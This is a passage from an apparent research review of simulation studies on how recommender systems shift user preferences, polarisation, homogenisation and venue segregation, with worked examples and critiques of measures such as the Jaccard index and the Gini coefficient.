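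The table shows results from Dean and Morgenstern's formula for a user who starts with a typical positive overlap. The last column is the number of showings needed to raise that overlap to 0.9 when η = 0.1.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Angle | Showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° | 8 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 55° | 12 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 79° | 25 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84° | 32 |

Extra dimensions delay this kind of drift but don't prevent it. The process takes four times as long with 100 dimensions as with 2, and even with 10,000 it would take only 56 showings. Extra dimensions also make the eventual change larger. With 2 dimensions, the user's preferences turn through 45°. With 100, they turn through 84°, and the user ends up loving an item that was worth only 0.1 to them at the start.

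A real recommender would not choose an item at random. In 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random items has an overlap of about 0.3 with a given user, and raising that to 0.9 takes about 20 showings. A large catalogue therefore makes up for some of the delay and reduces how far the user has to move.

The number of dimensions matters more for spillover, the effect of items about one topic on a person's liking for another. Before rescaling, showing q once changes the user's liking for another item r by η(p·q)(q·r). If the directions are random, each dot product is typically about 1/√d, so the change is typically about η/d. With η = 0.1, that is 0.05 in two dimensions and 0.001 in 100. Typical likings are also smaller in 100 dimensions, but the change still falls from about 7% to 1% of the liking for r.

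A simulation with two dimensions is likely to exaggerate side effects. On Carroll and colleagues' circle, for example, any change in a user's angle changes how much they like nearly every item. With 100 unrelated dimensions, a recommender could make someone much keener on baking while barely affecting their politics. Rescaling still causes some spillover, as in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, because it shrinks other tastes when one grows. That may be reasonable if p describes how people divide their time, but less so if it describes how much they enjoy things, since people can learn to like baking without liking football any less.

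### What happens to polarisation

Research on opinion dynamics compares few and many dimensions more directly. In their review of the field, *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that most of the models they cover treat each topic as a dimension. The two models below simulate people influencing one another without a recommender, so they apply to recommender systems only by analogy.

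Schweighofer, Garcia and Schweitzer (2020), in *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment*, simulated people who each have an opinion on every issue and meet in random pairs. In their first such model, if two people's opinion vectors are less than 90° apart, the vectors turn until they point the same way. Otherwise, neither person's opinions change. With two issues, nearly all of the 2,500 simulated people ended up in two camps whose opinion vectors pointed in opposite directions.

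With 28 issues, they could no longer produce this result, for the geometric reason above. In two dimensions, the angle between two random people is equally likely to take any value from 0° to 180°. In 28 dimensions, about two-thirds of pairs are within 11° of a right angle, and the chance that two people start less than 45° apart falls from one in four to less than one in 10,000. Hardly anyone begins with a close ally or a direct opponent. Very little happens unless people are willing to interact across wide angles, in which case nearly everybody can influence nearly everybody else and the population reaches consensus.

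Schweighofer and colleagues then added repulsion, so that people whose opinions were more than 90° apart pushed each other further away. Polarisation returned, even with 28 issues rather than 2. In one run with some random noise, a single axis came to account for about 60% of the variation in opinions.

It is unclear whether people repel each other in this way. Schweighofer and colleagues cite experiments in which people moved away from positions they opposed, and a more recent study that found no such effect but tested only one issue at a time. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, users move away from items they dislike. Without this repulsion, people who disliked an item shown to everyone would stay where they were, and the population would not split into opposite camps.

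Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Ideological polarization in static networks*, studied what changes when people hold opinions on two topics instead of one. Their 10,000 simulated people have about ten neighbours each and give more weight to those who share their views (homophily). Adding a second topic allows more kinds of division. People may split on one topic while agreeing on the other, form four camps, or form two camps whose members agree on both topics. The homophily needed to keep a population divided depends on the kind of division. When the topics are unrelated, moderate homophily tends to produce a split on one topic only, which lasts a long time but is not truly stable. When the topics are related, people leave the mixed positions and gather in the two camps with matching opinions.

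### When many opinions amount to one

A good defence of low-dimensional models is that people's opinions on different policies are correlated. Schweighofer and colleagues point out, for example, that someone who favours legalising cannabis is more likely to oppose nuclear energy. If opinions on most issues are correlated like this, people's opinions on 28 issues may have an effective dimension close to one, and a simulation that places each person on a left-right line loses little.

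The overlap formula is one way to quantify this. Random directions in d dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so if people's opinions have a mean squared overlap of m, they behave in this respect as if they had 1/m dimensions. Suppose one axis accounts for 60% of the variation in 28 opinions, as in the run with repulsion, and the other 27 axes share the rest equally. Then m is roughly 0.6² + 27 × (0.4/27)², or 0.37, and the effective dimension is about 2.7. Spillover among the 28 opinions would be nearly as strong as in a toy model with two or three dimensions.

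That figure comes from a simulation, but there is evidence that real opinions are aligned too. Schweighofer and colleagues cite research on surveys and voting records in which a single left-right axis explains most of the variation in policy positions. They also cite work showing that political elites' opinions are much more aligned than the general public's. An estimate based on legislators' votes would therefore understate the effective dimension of an ordinary person's politics. A single number may describe a committed partisan fairly well, but it may be less accurate for the many people who use a platform mostly for things other than politics.

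For films and music, the length of the vectors that recommenders use is only a loose indication of the effective dimension of people's tastes. Engineers use dozens of numbers because that helps predict what people will pick, which suggests that one or two would lose useful information. But some of those numbers may hardly vary between users, and others may reflect quirks of the catalogue, so the effective dimension could be much lower.

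If this is right, the toy models are more defensible for partisan politics than for entertainment. Correlation also makes spillover a more serious concern in politics, because a recommender that changes someone's view on one issue may also shift their views on several others. But correlation across a population doesn't prove that this happens. People may hold two opinions together because they belong to the same party, and changing one person's mind about the first might leave their second opinion unchanged.

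### When only some users respond

Adding dimensions to a model still leaves everyone following the same rule. In the 30-step example from the previous section, ten right-wing items raised a strongly left-wing user's click rate on left-wing items from 40% to 75%. The detour yielded 16 clicks, compared with 12 for showing left-wing items throughout. Suppose now that only a share q of these users responds, and the rest go on clicking on 40% of left-wing items whatever they see. The detour yields only

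10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.4 = 9 clicks

from a user who doesn't respond. If the recommender can't tell the two kinds of user apart, the detour pays when

16q + 9(1 − q) > 12,

which requires q to be greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

A small difference in the population can therefore have a large effect on what people see. If 40% of users respond, the recommender gets the most clicks by leaving everyone alone. If 50% respond, it gets the most clicks by putting everyone through the detour, even though this raises the average only from 12 clicks to 12.5. The half who don't respond are then shown ten items they mostly dislike, and their preferences don't change.

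If the recommender can identify the users who respond, the threshold disappears. With 40% responding, it can use the detour on them alone and average 13.6 clicks. Differences between users therefore help a recommender that can tell users apart, and protect people only from one that treats everyone alike. Telling users apart efficiently is hard in a single session, because a user's response shows only after the recommender has used some steps on unpopular items. It would be much easier for a platform with months of records on each person.

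### Different kinds of response

People may also differ in how their preferences change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into rules for updating a preference vector. Under mere exposure, people like something more the more often they see it. Under operant conditioning, their preferences move towards items that are better than they expected and away from items that are worse. Under hedonic adaptation, their preferences drift back to a personal baseline regardless of what they see.

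The table applies each rule to someone whose liking for sport is 0.2 and who sees one sports item, at position 1 on the same scale. The strength of each effect is 0.1, the baseline is 0, and the person expects items worth 0.5, based on past experience. The last column shows the long-run result if the recommender always shows the item with the highest predicted rating.

| Rule | Liking after one item | Long run |
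|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.28 | Settles on one repeated item |
| Operant conditioning | 0.17 | Swings between enthusiasm and boredom |
| Hedonic adaptation | 0.18 | Returns to the baseline |

The same item raises the person's interest in sport under one rule and lowers it under the other two. Curmei and colleagues ran simulations with two dimensions and 1,000 items, and with eight dimensions and 5,000 items. The swings under operant conditioning appeared in both, so the choice of rule seems to matter more for this effect than the number of dimensions.

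All three effects have some experimental support, though not from recommender systems. In one study that Curmei and colleagues describe, people rated the proportions of unfamiliar products 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale each additional time they saw them. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the unfamiliarity. In another study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to data from a recommender, and they know of no psychological research showing the swings that their version of operant conditioning predicts. They suggest looking for these swings in a live system, where ratings should stay fairly steady if mere exposure dominates.

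They also object to models in which interest grows without limit, since nobody has an infinite interest in one type of content. Their own rules keep preferences within bounds whatever the recommender does, so Jiang and colleagues' strongest result, that interests can go to plus or minus infinity, would be impossible under any of these rules.

A recommender can look better than it is when users' preferences change. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that suggests only items in the direction the user's preferences have recently moved. With users who follow the mere-exposure rule, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and the diversity of what users consumed, because it pushed their preferences around the space faster. Homogenisation, if measured by how narrow each user's consumption was, would therefore have appeared to improve.

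### Boredom and resistance

Under operant conditioning, people tire of an item once it stops exceeding their expectations, but familiarity can also cause boredom directly. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Samsun Knight, 2026) summarises a model in which people enjoy a style more after moderate exposure and less after too much. Knight's example is hip-hop, which sounded strange to many listeners in the 1970s. A recommender that tested it on them for a few weeks would have recorded low engagement and dropped it, because they needed more time to come to like it.

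The recommender in this model can fail in two ways. It may model the effect of familiarity correctly but plan over too short a period to benefit from building up a taste, or it may treat familiarity as quality and show people a favourite until they tire of it. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because it correctly predicts the boredom it causes. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials and that the recommender eventually stopped exploring. Moderate prediction errors improved the simulated listeners' long-run enjoyment, because they gave listeners breaks from favourites and exposed them to unfamiliar styles.

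In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a little noise made interests degenerate faster. That simulation measures how fast interests change, while Knight's measures enjoyment, but the two also assume different users. In Jiang and colleagues' model, users never tire of an item with a positive δ, so an accidental recommendation can start a new interest that keeps growing. In Knight's model, the same accident may introduce someone to a style they will enjoy and later tire of.

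Boredom with one item can also spill over to similar items. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) leaves this out because it models boredom separately for each item. Its conclusion gives the example of a diner who is sick of one restaurant's pizza and will probably avoid another pizzeria too. Whether a break from one item restores interest in it depends on how similar the replacements are, and a model can represent that only if its items share dimensions.

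The right amount of novelty probably also differs from user to user. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that platforms usually increase exploration until average performance falls, by which time some users may already be worse off. Knight's moderate noise could be too much for a listener who wants familiar songs after work and too little for one who is always looking for new ones.

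Users may also resist having their opinions shifted. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models more varied behaviour but keeps a single dimension, giving each user one opinion between −1 and 1. When a user clicks, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their neighbours' opinions and the recommended item. When they don't click, the average leaves out the item. A reactive user reduces their chance of clicking whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started.

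If a user has no social network, their own current opinion replaces the neighbours' opinions in the average. For example, such a user might start at 0 while the platform keeps recommending items at 1, with weights of 0.4 on the original opinion, 0.3 on the current opinion and 0.3 on the item. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at 0.43. If they then stop clicking, it falls to 0.18 after one step and 0.08 after two. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that a reactive user's chance of clicking goes to zero if the recommendations and the neighbours' opinions stay far enough from the user's original opinion. The platform can still influence that user indirectly through neighbours who click.

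This kind of resistance would end the detour, since a user who stops clicking is of no value to a system that collects clicks. But it depends on people noticing that their opinions have changed and wanting to change them back, and people who have adopted a new belief usually think their old one was wrong.

### When the recommender has too few dimensions

The users in a simulation may have preferences with many dimensions while the recommender represents them with only a few. Many recommenders start from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty, and the recommender fills the gaps by assuming that a few patterns explain all the ratings. The number of patterns is called the rank of the approximation.

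*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows how this can fail people with minority tastes. In a simplified version, suppose 90 users like 20 popular books and 10 users like 5 niche ones. Everyone rates the books they like 1 and the others 0. Two patterns describe the table of ratings perfectly, but a recommender that can keep only one will keep the larger. It then reproduces 1,800 of the 1,850 ratings of 1, or 97%, but predicts that the 10 minority users like nothing. In the paper's model, such users end up with popular items.

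Readers with uncommon tastes have preferences as definite as anyone else's, but those preferences account for too little of the data for the recommender's approximation to preserve them. If these readers choose popular books because those are the ones on offer, their behaviour becomes more like everyone else's without any change in their preferences. A toy model with two preference dimensions, both known to the recommender, would miss this problem.

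Fedorova and colleagues also studied a remedy that users have tried themselves. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, they can make the minority pattern large enough for the recommender to keep. If they do this too much, the recommender will start to misclassify them as members of the minority. In a survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

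To test the idea, they trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books using records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. The model mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. They then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books appeared to have also supported ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy changed very little. Unlike the method in their theory, a language model does not keep a fixed number of patterns, so the test suggests that the problem extends beyond that method, though it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

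Users with niche tastes may instead leave. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a recommender that learns to tell majority users from niche users. Users' preferences stay fixed, but they are more likely to return after good recommendations and less likely to after bad ones. When niche users stay away, the recommender gets less data about them and its recommendations for them get even worse. In one simulation, both groups stayed when the majority group made up 25% of users, but the niche group eventually disappeared when the groups were the same size. The tipping point was 35%, and it was this low because the two groups had similar features. When their features were different enough, both groups stayed whatever their sizes.

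Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mainly chose niche music went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular music. Poor recommendations could explain the gap, and listeners who left tended to click on items lower down the list. But people with niche tastes might also be more likely to use several services or to want music the catalogue lacks. In the simulations, training the recommender to make errors equally often for both groups reduced the loss of niche users.

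## Why simulations of the same question disagree

Four well-known simulations of the filter bubble have results that seem to conflict. The filter bubble is the idea that recommender systems show people an ever narrower range of things that suit the tastes they already have. In two of the simulations, recommenders make people's consumption too alike. In the third, users' own reactions cause the narrowing, and in the fourth, recommenders reduce it.

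### Four studies of narrowing

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each has a preference vector of 20 numbers, and ten new items arrive at every step. A user picks one item per step and never picks the same one twice. The choice depends on how much the user expects to like the item, multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place gets 16% of the weight it would get in first place. Users already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them, so the recommender influences them mainly through the order of the list.

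Chaney and colleagues measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the one the recommender considered most similar. They calculated each pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number at least one of them had. They then compared this overlap with what it would have been under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly and then fell back. When they retrained them at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made paired users more alike than the ideal one did, and the difference kept growing.

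*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens. In each of 20 simulated rounds, a recommender gave every user a list of films, and the user accepted films with a probability that depended only on each film's position in the list. The paper described people's profiles by their mix of 18 genres and compared men's and women's mixes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence fell sharply under all three recommenders tested. Most of the change was in the women's profiles, because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings and the recommenders tended to recommend films that men had rated.

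This convergence is almost unavoidable when users accept whatever is near the top of the list. Suppose men's profiles are 60% action and 40% drama, and women's are the reverse, a divergence of 0.08. If everyone doubles the length of their profile from lists that are 60% action, the women's profiles become half action and half drama, the men's stay the same, and the divergence falls to 0.02. This can happen without anyone's taste changing. Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how the system represents people's preferences, not the preferences themselves.

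*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users who also have fixed tastes but don't know how much they will like an item until they try it. There are 200 items in a circle, with similar items next to each other, and each user tries 20. Liking one item raises a user's expectations of its neighbours. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5, a user who expected a value of 0 from every item and gets 0.5 from the first will now expect 0.25 from the items beside it and 0.125 from the items two places away. The user's next choice is therefore a neighbour. If the first item's value is −0.5 instead, an adventurous user will move further away, but a sufficiently cautious one will stay close, where the values are less uncertain.

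Without recommendations, these users' successive choices get closer together. The recommender shows them how much people in general value each item, which leads them to parts of the circle they would not have tried. Each user therefore consumes a wider range of items, but different users' choices overlap more because everybody receives the same information.

Jiang and colleagues' model, described earlier, is the only one of the four in which preferences change.

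| Study | Do tastes change? | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Overlap between similar users | Ideal recommender | More alike |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Not modelled | Gap between men's and women's genres | Starting profiles | More alike |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Movement of one user's interests | Starting interests | Users' responses drive it and recommenders change the speed |
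| Aridor and colleagues | No | Distance between one user's successive choices | No recommender | Less narrow |
| Aridor and colleagues | No | Overlap between users | No recommender | More alike |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "homogenisation" to mean either that each person's choices become narrower or that different people's choices become more alike. If a recommender leads someone who watches only horror films and someone who watches only westerns to watch the same mixture of the two, each person's viewing becomes broader, but the two people's viewing becomes identical. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, point out that when Aridor and colleagues used a measure similar to Chaney and colleagues', they got a similar answer. The agreement holds even with a different baseline, because users in Aridor and colleagues' model overlapped more with each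 other under the ordinary recommender than under one that knew everyone's true tastes. But Winecoff and colleagues warn against combining the rest of the results, because the simulations also differ in their items, users and recommenders.

Three of these four simulations are not much help in judging whether recommenders change what people want, because they hold tastes fixed or leave them out. Any narrowing they find is in behaviour or in the platform's records.

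### One line of code

Even researchers who agree on the Jaccard index can get opposite results from it. Winecoff and colleagues discovered this when they tried to reproduce Chaney and colleagues' study with T-RECS, a free software package they were building for such simulations (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, *T-RECS*, 2021). They worked from the published paper without asking for the original code, which took months and required meetings about the meaning of single phrases. For example, they couldn't tell whether a new item that the system added to a user's list at one step would stay there afterwards. Details like this turned out to affect the results.

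The replication had the same 100 users, 20 preference dimensions and ten new items per step. For the first 10 steps the system showed random items, and for the next 90 it made recommendations, retraining after each step. The replication used 400 trials, compared with ten in the original, to average out chance differences. Its matrix factorisation was not identical to the original's, but the results were broadly similar. Repeated training again homogenised users much more than a single round did.

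Early on, however, they had assumed that they should pair users by their true preferences rather than by the recommender's estimates. This seemed sensible because true preferences never change in the simulation, so they could use the same pairs throughout and for every recommender. The two versions differ by one line of code out of hundreds. But when Winecoff and colleagues paired users by true preferences, matrix factorisation homogenised them less, rather than more, than the ideal recommender did. So did content filtering, which recommends items with attributes similar to those of items the user has chosen before.

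An invented example shows how this can happen. Ann and Bea love comedies, and Carl and Dev love thrillers. Each watches four films. In the table, C means comedy and T means thriller.

| Viewer | With the ideal recommender | With a flawed recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | C1, C2, C3, C4 | C1, C2, T1, T2 |
| Bea | C1, C2, C3, C5 | C1, C3, T4, T5 |
| Carl | T1, T2, T3, T4 | C1, C2, T1, T3 |
| Dev | T1, T2, T3, T5 | C3, T3, T4, T5 |

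The flawed recommender wrongly identifies Ann as most like Carl and Bea as most like Dev. If we use those pairs, Ann and Carl share three of the five films that at least one of them has watched, so their Jaccard index is 3/5, or 0.6. With the ideal recommender, they share none. The figures are the same for Bea and Dev, so the flawed recommender appears to have raised the overlap from 0 to 0.6.

If we now pair people by their true tastes, Ann and Bea have an index of 0.6 with the ideal recommender, but with the flawed one they share only one film out of seven, which gives 0.14. Carl and Dev's figures are again the same. The flawed recommender now appears to make people much less alike, although everyone has watched the same films as before.

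Both measures are reasonable, but they test different things. Pairing users by the recommender's estimates tests whether people it treats as similar end up with similar items. That result is expected, since the recommender gives them similar lists. Pairing users by true preferences tests whether people with the same tastes end up with the same items, which is partly what a good recommender should achieve. On this measure, the ideal recommender homogenised users far more than the random one did, so a low score may just mean the recommendations were bad. Researchers also couldn't use this measure on a real platform, where true preferences are hidden.

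Pairing people at random is a better way to test whether everybody is becoming the same. Chaney and colleagues did this too, and found that every recommender except the random one homogenised users more than the ideal one did. A popularity ranking had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The changed line of code doesn't affect this result, because random pairs don't depend on anyone's preferences, true or estimated. In the four-viewer example, the average index over all six possible pairs is 0.20 with the ideal recommender and 0.27 with the flawed one, a much smaller difference than either of the other measures gives. The replication therefore casts doubt on Chaney and colleagues' claim about similar users, but not on their claim about the population as a whole.

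Another weakness of the Jaccard index is that it counts only exact matches. Lucherini and colleagues extended the simulation with creators who make more of whatever users have just chosen. Suppose two users are each loyal to a different creator, and the two creators' work gradually becomes more alike. The users' consumption is converging, but they still have no items in common, so the index stays at zero. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) also raises the problem that snapshots and time series can lead to opposite conclusions about diversity.

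Lucherini and colleagues also reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, the spread of information online and opinion dynamics. Researchers had written their own software for 12 of them, and what the studies measured varied widely. The four studies of narrowing are therefore fairly typical.

### What an unrealistic model can establish

Winecoff and colleagues argue that researchers should hold simulations to the standards of experiments. They distinguish between two reasons for building a model, one of which is to predict what a real system will do. In the 1950s, for example, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working physical model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam. Pumps imitated the flow of water, and the engineers calibrated them with measurements from the bay. Tests with the model suggested that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do disastrous ecological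 damage. A model can support this sort of prediction only if it behaves like the real system in the ways that matter.

The other example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Its simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the neighbourhood becomes segregated. The model leaves out nearly everything about real housing, but it shows that a preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. Adding realistic details such as prices and discrimination might even have made the model less useful, because it would have been harder to tell what caused the segregation.

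This is a good defence of Aridor and colleagues. Their model arranges 200 items in a circle, unlike any real film catalogue, but it shows that people can narrow their own choices just by learning from similar items. When they set the correlation between neighbouring items to zero, the narrowing disappeared, as it should if they had identified the cause. The defence doesn't extend to a claim that recommenders broaden what people watch on Netflix, which would require something closer to the bay model than any of the four simulations. Mansoury and colleagues came nearest by using real ratings, but they hand-wrote the rule for how users respond.

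Schelling's example also doesn't justify using a measure whose result depends on one line of code. If a model is meant to show that one thing causes another, researchers need to define the effect clearly. Winecoff and colleagues want simulation studies to share their code and include a few standard measures, even when the researchers also need a new one. Lucherini and colleagues add that papers should report how much results vary between runs. These practices would make simulations more reliable as evidence about their own models, but they wouldn't make the models any more like real platforms. In the blog post *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues praise Chaney and colleagues' study while describing it as "a statement about a model and not a real platform".

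Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, suggests a way to use simulations when nobody knows which assumptions are right. Researchers can vary an assumption, plot how the result changes, and leave later research to find where a real system lies on the curve. If modest changes in the assumptions substantially change the results on a measure, Ekstrand would treat those results as highly tentative. This applies to Chaney and colleagues' result for similar users. Aridor and colleagues do better because they ran their model with 900 combinations of settings, but every run used the same circle of items and the same kind of learning.

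### Simulations beside other evidence

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of simulations with other kinds of study. It sorts 144 articles by method and outcome. In online retail, which in the survey includes music and films, recommenders tend to increase the variety of what each person consumes and reduce the variety across the whole population. Aridor and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern, so a very unrealistic model correctly predicts the usual direction in this case. There are exceptions, such as an experiment in the survey on podcasts at Spotify, which found the reverse.

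Simulations and experiments differ much more on political polarisation. The survey lists ten simulations of polarisation on social media and five controlled experiments. Most of the simulations produce polarisation under at least some settings, often because the researchers made the recommender favour people or content that users already agree with. None of the experiments found a significant overall effect, although in one, prolonged use of a recommender that favoured negative news increased hostility towards the other side. Pappalardo and colleagues' own summaries of the experiments contradict the statement in their discussion that polarisation emerges consistently in all studies and platforms.

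The simulations may still be right, because experiments on real platforms usually last a few months at most, while a simulation can run until opinions settle. Lucherini and colleagues argue in their blog post that a platform and its users evolve together over a long period, and that studies of real platforms tend to miss this because they look at a moment in time. This criticism is fair, but it is not evidence for the simulations, whose long-run predictions are hard to test for the same reason. Results on "polarisation" are also hard to compare, since Pappalardo and colleagues report at least twelve definitions of the word in the literature.

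They call for standard datasets and simulation frameworks. They also propose "quasi-simulations", in which researchers train a recommender on data from a real platform and then simulate how users respond to it. Researchers have continued to build frameworks, including the one in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025).

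## Simulations fitted to real data and checked against live results

A fitted simulation takes some of its numbers from records of what people did. The records can supply the users, the items, how often each person shops, or the probability that someone will click on a given item. They make it practical to include thousands of items and to retrain the recommender regularly on its users' choices, as real platforms do. But researchers rarely fit everything, and they often write by hand the rule for how users respond to recommendations.

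The music service Deezer released one of the more thoroughly fitted simulations. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes 974,960 anonymous users, each represented by a vector x of 97 numbers derived mostly from the songs they had played. Each playlist also has a vector, θ, estimated from clicks in January 2020. The chance that a user streams a playlist they see is 1/(1 + e^(−x·θ)). This is far more detailed than a toy model with one or two preference dimensions. But because each user's 97 numbers never change, the simulator can help Deezer decide which playlists to show people but can't predict whether showing them will alter anyone's taste.

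### Two years of shopping and listening

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated customers of Amazon and members of Last.fm, a website that records the music its members play. After filtering, the data covered 1,021 customers and 1,448 items for Amazon, and 366 members and 9,254 artists for Last.fm. The Amazon "items" seem to be product categories, since the examples include "coffee" and "electrical outlet".

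They used six months of records to train and test each of eight recommenders, then simulated the next 24 months day by day. Each simulated user chooses as many items each day as the real person did that day. For each choice, the user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise, the user picks from a candidate set in which 40% of the items are popular with everybody, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user. The recommender retrains at the end of every month.

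Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone has chosen all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a single item dominates. At the end of the two years, consumption was clearly more diverse among Last.fm users with higher adoption rates. On Amazon the effect was mild, and with some recommenders diversity fell slightly at intermediate adoption rates. The earlier version of the study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that the gain on Amazon came mainly from medium and heavy buyers, while diversity hardly changed among light buyers.

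Across the whole population, Amazon purchases became more concentrated. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, overlap never rose by more than about 15%. These overlap averages cover all pairs of users, so they don't depend on which pairs are compared, a choice that reversed a result in Winecoff and colleagues' replication.

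At any fixed adoption rate, however, individual diversity fell from month to month, and Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is "illusory". That conclusion seems mistaken. The decline was similar at every adoption rate, apparently including zero, and a recommender can't cause a decline that also happens when nobody follows it. Comparing adoption rates comes closer to isolating the recommender's effect, and individual diversity rose with adoption.

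The measure may also account for some of the fall, because it covers a user's whole history. Suppose someone buys coffee and one thing they have never bought before each month. Their Gini coefficient is 0 after one month, 0.17 after two, 0.42 after 12 and 0.46 after 24. By this measure their consumption becomes less diverse, even though their habits stay the same and they keep buying new things.

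It is also worth asking how much personal taste these users have. When a user chooses without the recommender, the probability of picking an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where

V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + ξ.

Here s is the number of times all users have chosen the item, G is the Gini coefficient of this user's past choices, and c is the user's average number of interactions. The λ term gives rare items a boost, ξ is fresh random noise, and τ reflects how much the user explores. Since c is the same for every item, it has no effect on the choice. Without the rarity boost and the noise, the probability is proportional to

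(1 + s)^(G/τ).

If G and τ are both 0.5, an item with 99 past purchases is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 9. The formula does not represent whether a particular user likes a particular item. Someone who buys the same obscure tea every week will have a high G, so the formula will make them more likely to choose bestsellers. They can still choose the tea only because the candidate set includes past favourites.

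Barlacchi and colleagues reasonably call their choice rule a "structured null model". When η = 1, users don't follow even this rule and instead sample from the recommender's list according to its scores. So the simulation has real starting data, realistic retraining and many items, but its users have no lasting preferences that a recommender could shift.

### Restaurants without customers

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to eating out in Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. They gave each simulated resident a real person's schedule, taken from six months of GPS records and repeated to cover about three years. The simulations had 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas.

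The recommender affects only where residents eat. It suggests 20 venues within travelling distance, leaves out any that are full for the week, and retrains weekly on the previous four months of visits. In the main version, residents follow its suggestions on every food trip.

One outcome is the share of venues that no simulated resident visited in the previous three months. The other is income segregation, which Weng and colleagues measure from how a person divides their time among fellow visitors from four income groups. They add up the absolute differences between each group's share and one quarter and multiply by 2/3, which gives 0 for an even split and 1 for someone who meets only one group. A person whose time divides 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% scores 0.2.

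The table gives the results for Boston. Offline accuracy, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well each algorithm predicts visits that its recommendations did not influence.

| What the algorithm uses | Offline accuracy | Segregation | Venues without visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Venues with similar visitors | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| People with similar visits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
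| Everybody's movements | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| No recommender (observed visits) | | 0.291 | |

The algorithm with the highest offline accuracy sends people back to places they already know. In all four areas it also produced the most segregation, 15–21% more than in people's observed visits. In Boston, segregation among residents of the poorest neighbourhoods rose from 0.360 to 0.413.

Retraining accounted for more than half of the venues without visits. Across the four areas and four algorithms, 21–71% of venues had no visits by the end with retraining, compared with 5–30% when the algorithm trained only once. In Boston, Weng and colleagues also tested a simple remedy that moves less popular venues up the list. It reduced the share of venues without visits by 54–75% and lowered offline accuracy by less than 15%.

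These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real city, because real people don't follow every recommendation. Consider a venue that would get ten visits in three months without a recommender. If residents follow recommendations 75% of the time, the chance that none of those ten visits goes ahead is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With full adoption it is 100%, and the venue depends entirely on the recommender. When Weng and colleagues varied the adoption rate in Boston from 25% to 75%, the algorithms kept the same order on segregation, so the order is more trustworthy than the sizes of the effects. They used people's observed visits as a baseline but did not compare the simulated outcomes with the effects of a live recommender.

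### One recommender, simulated and then launched

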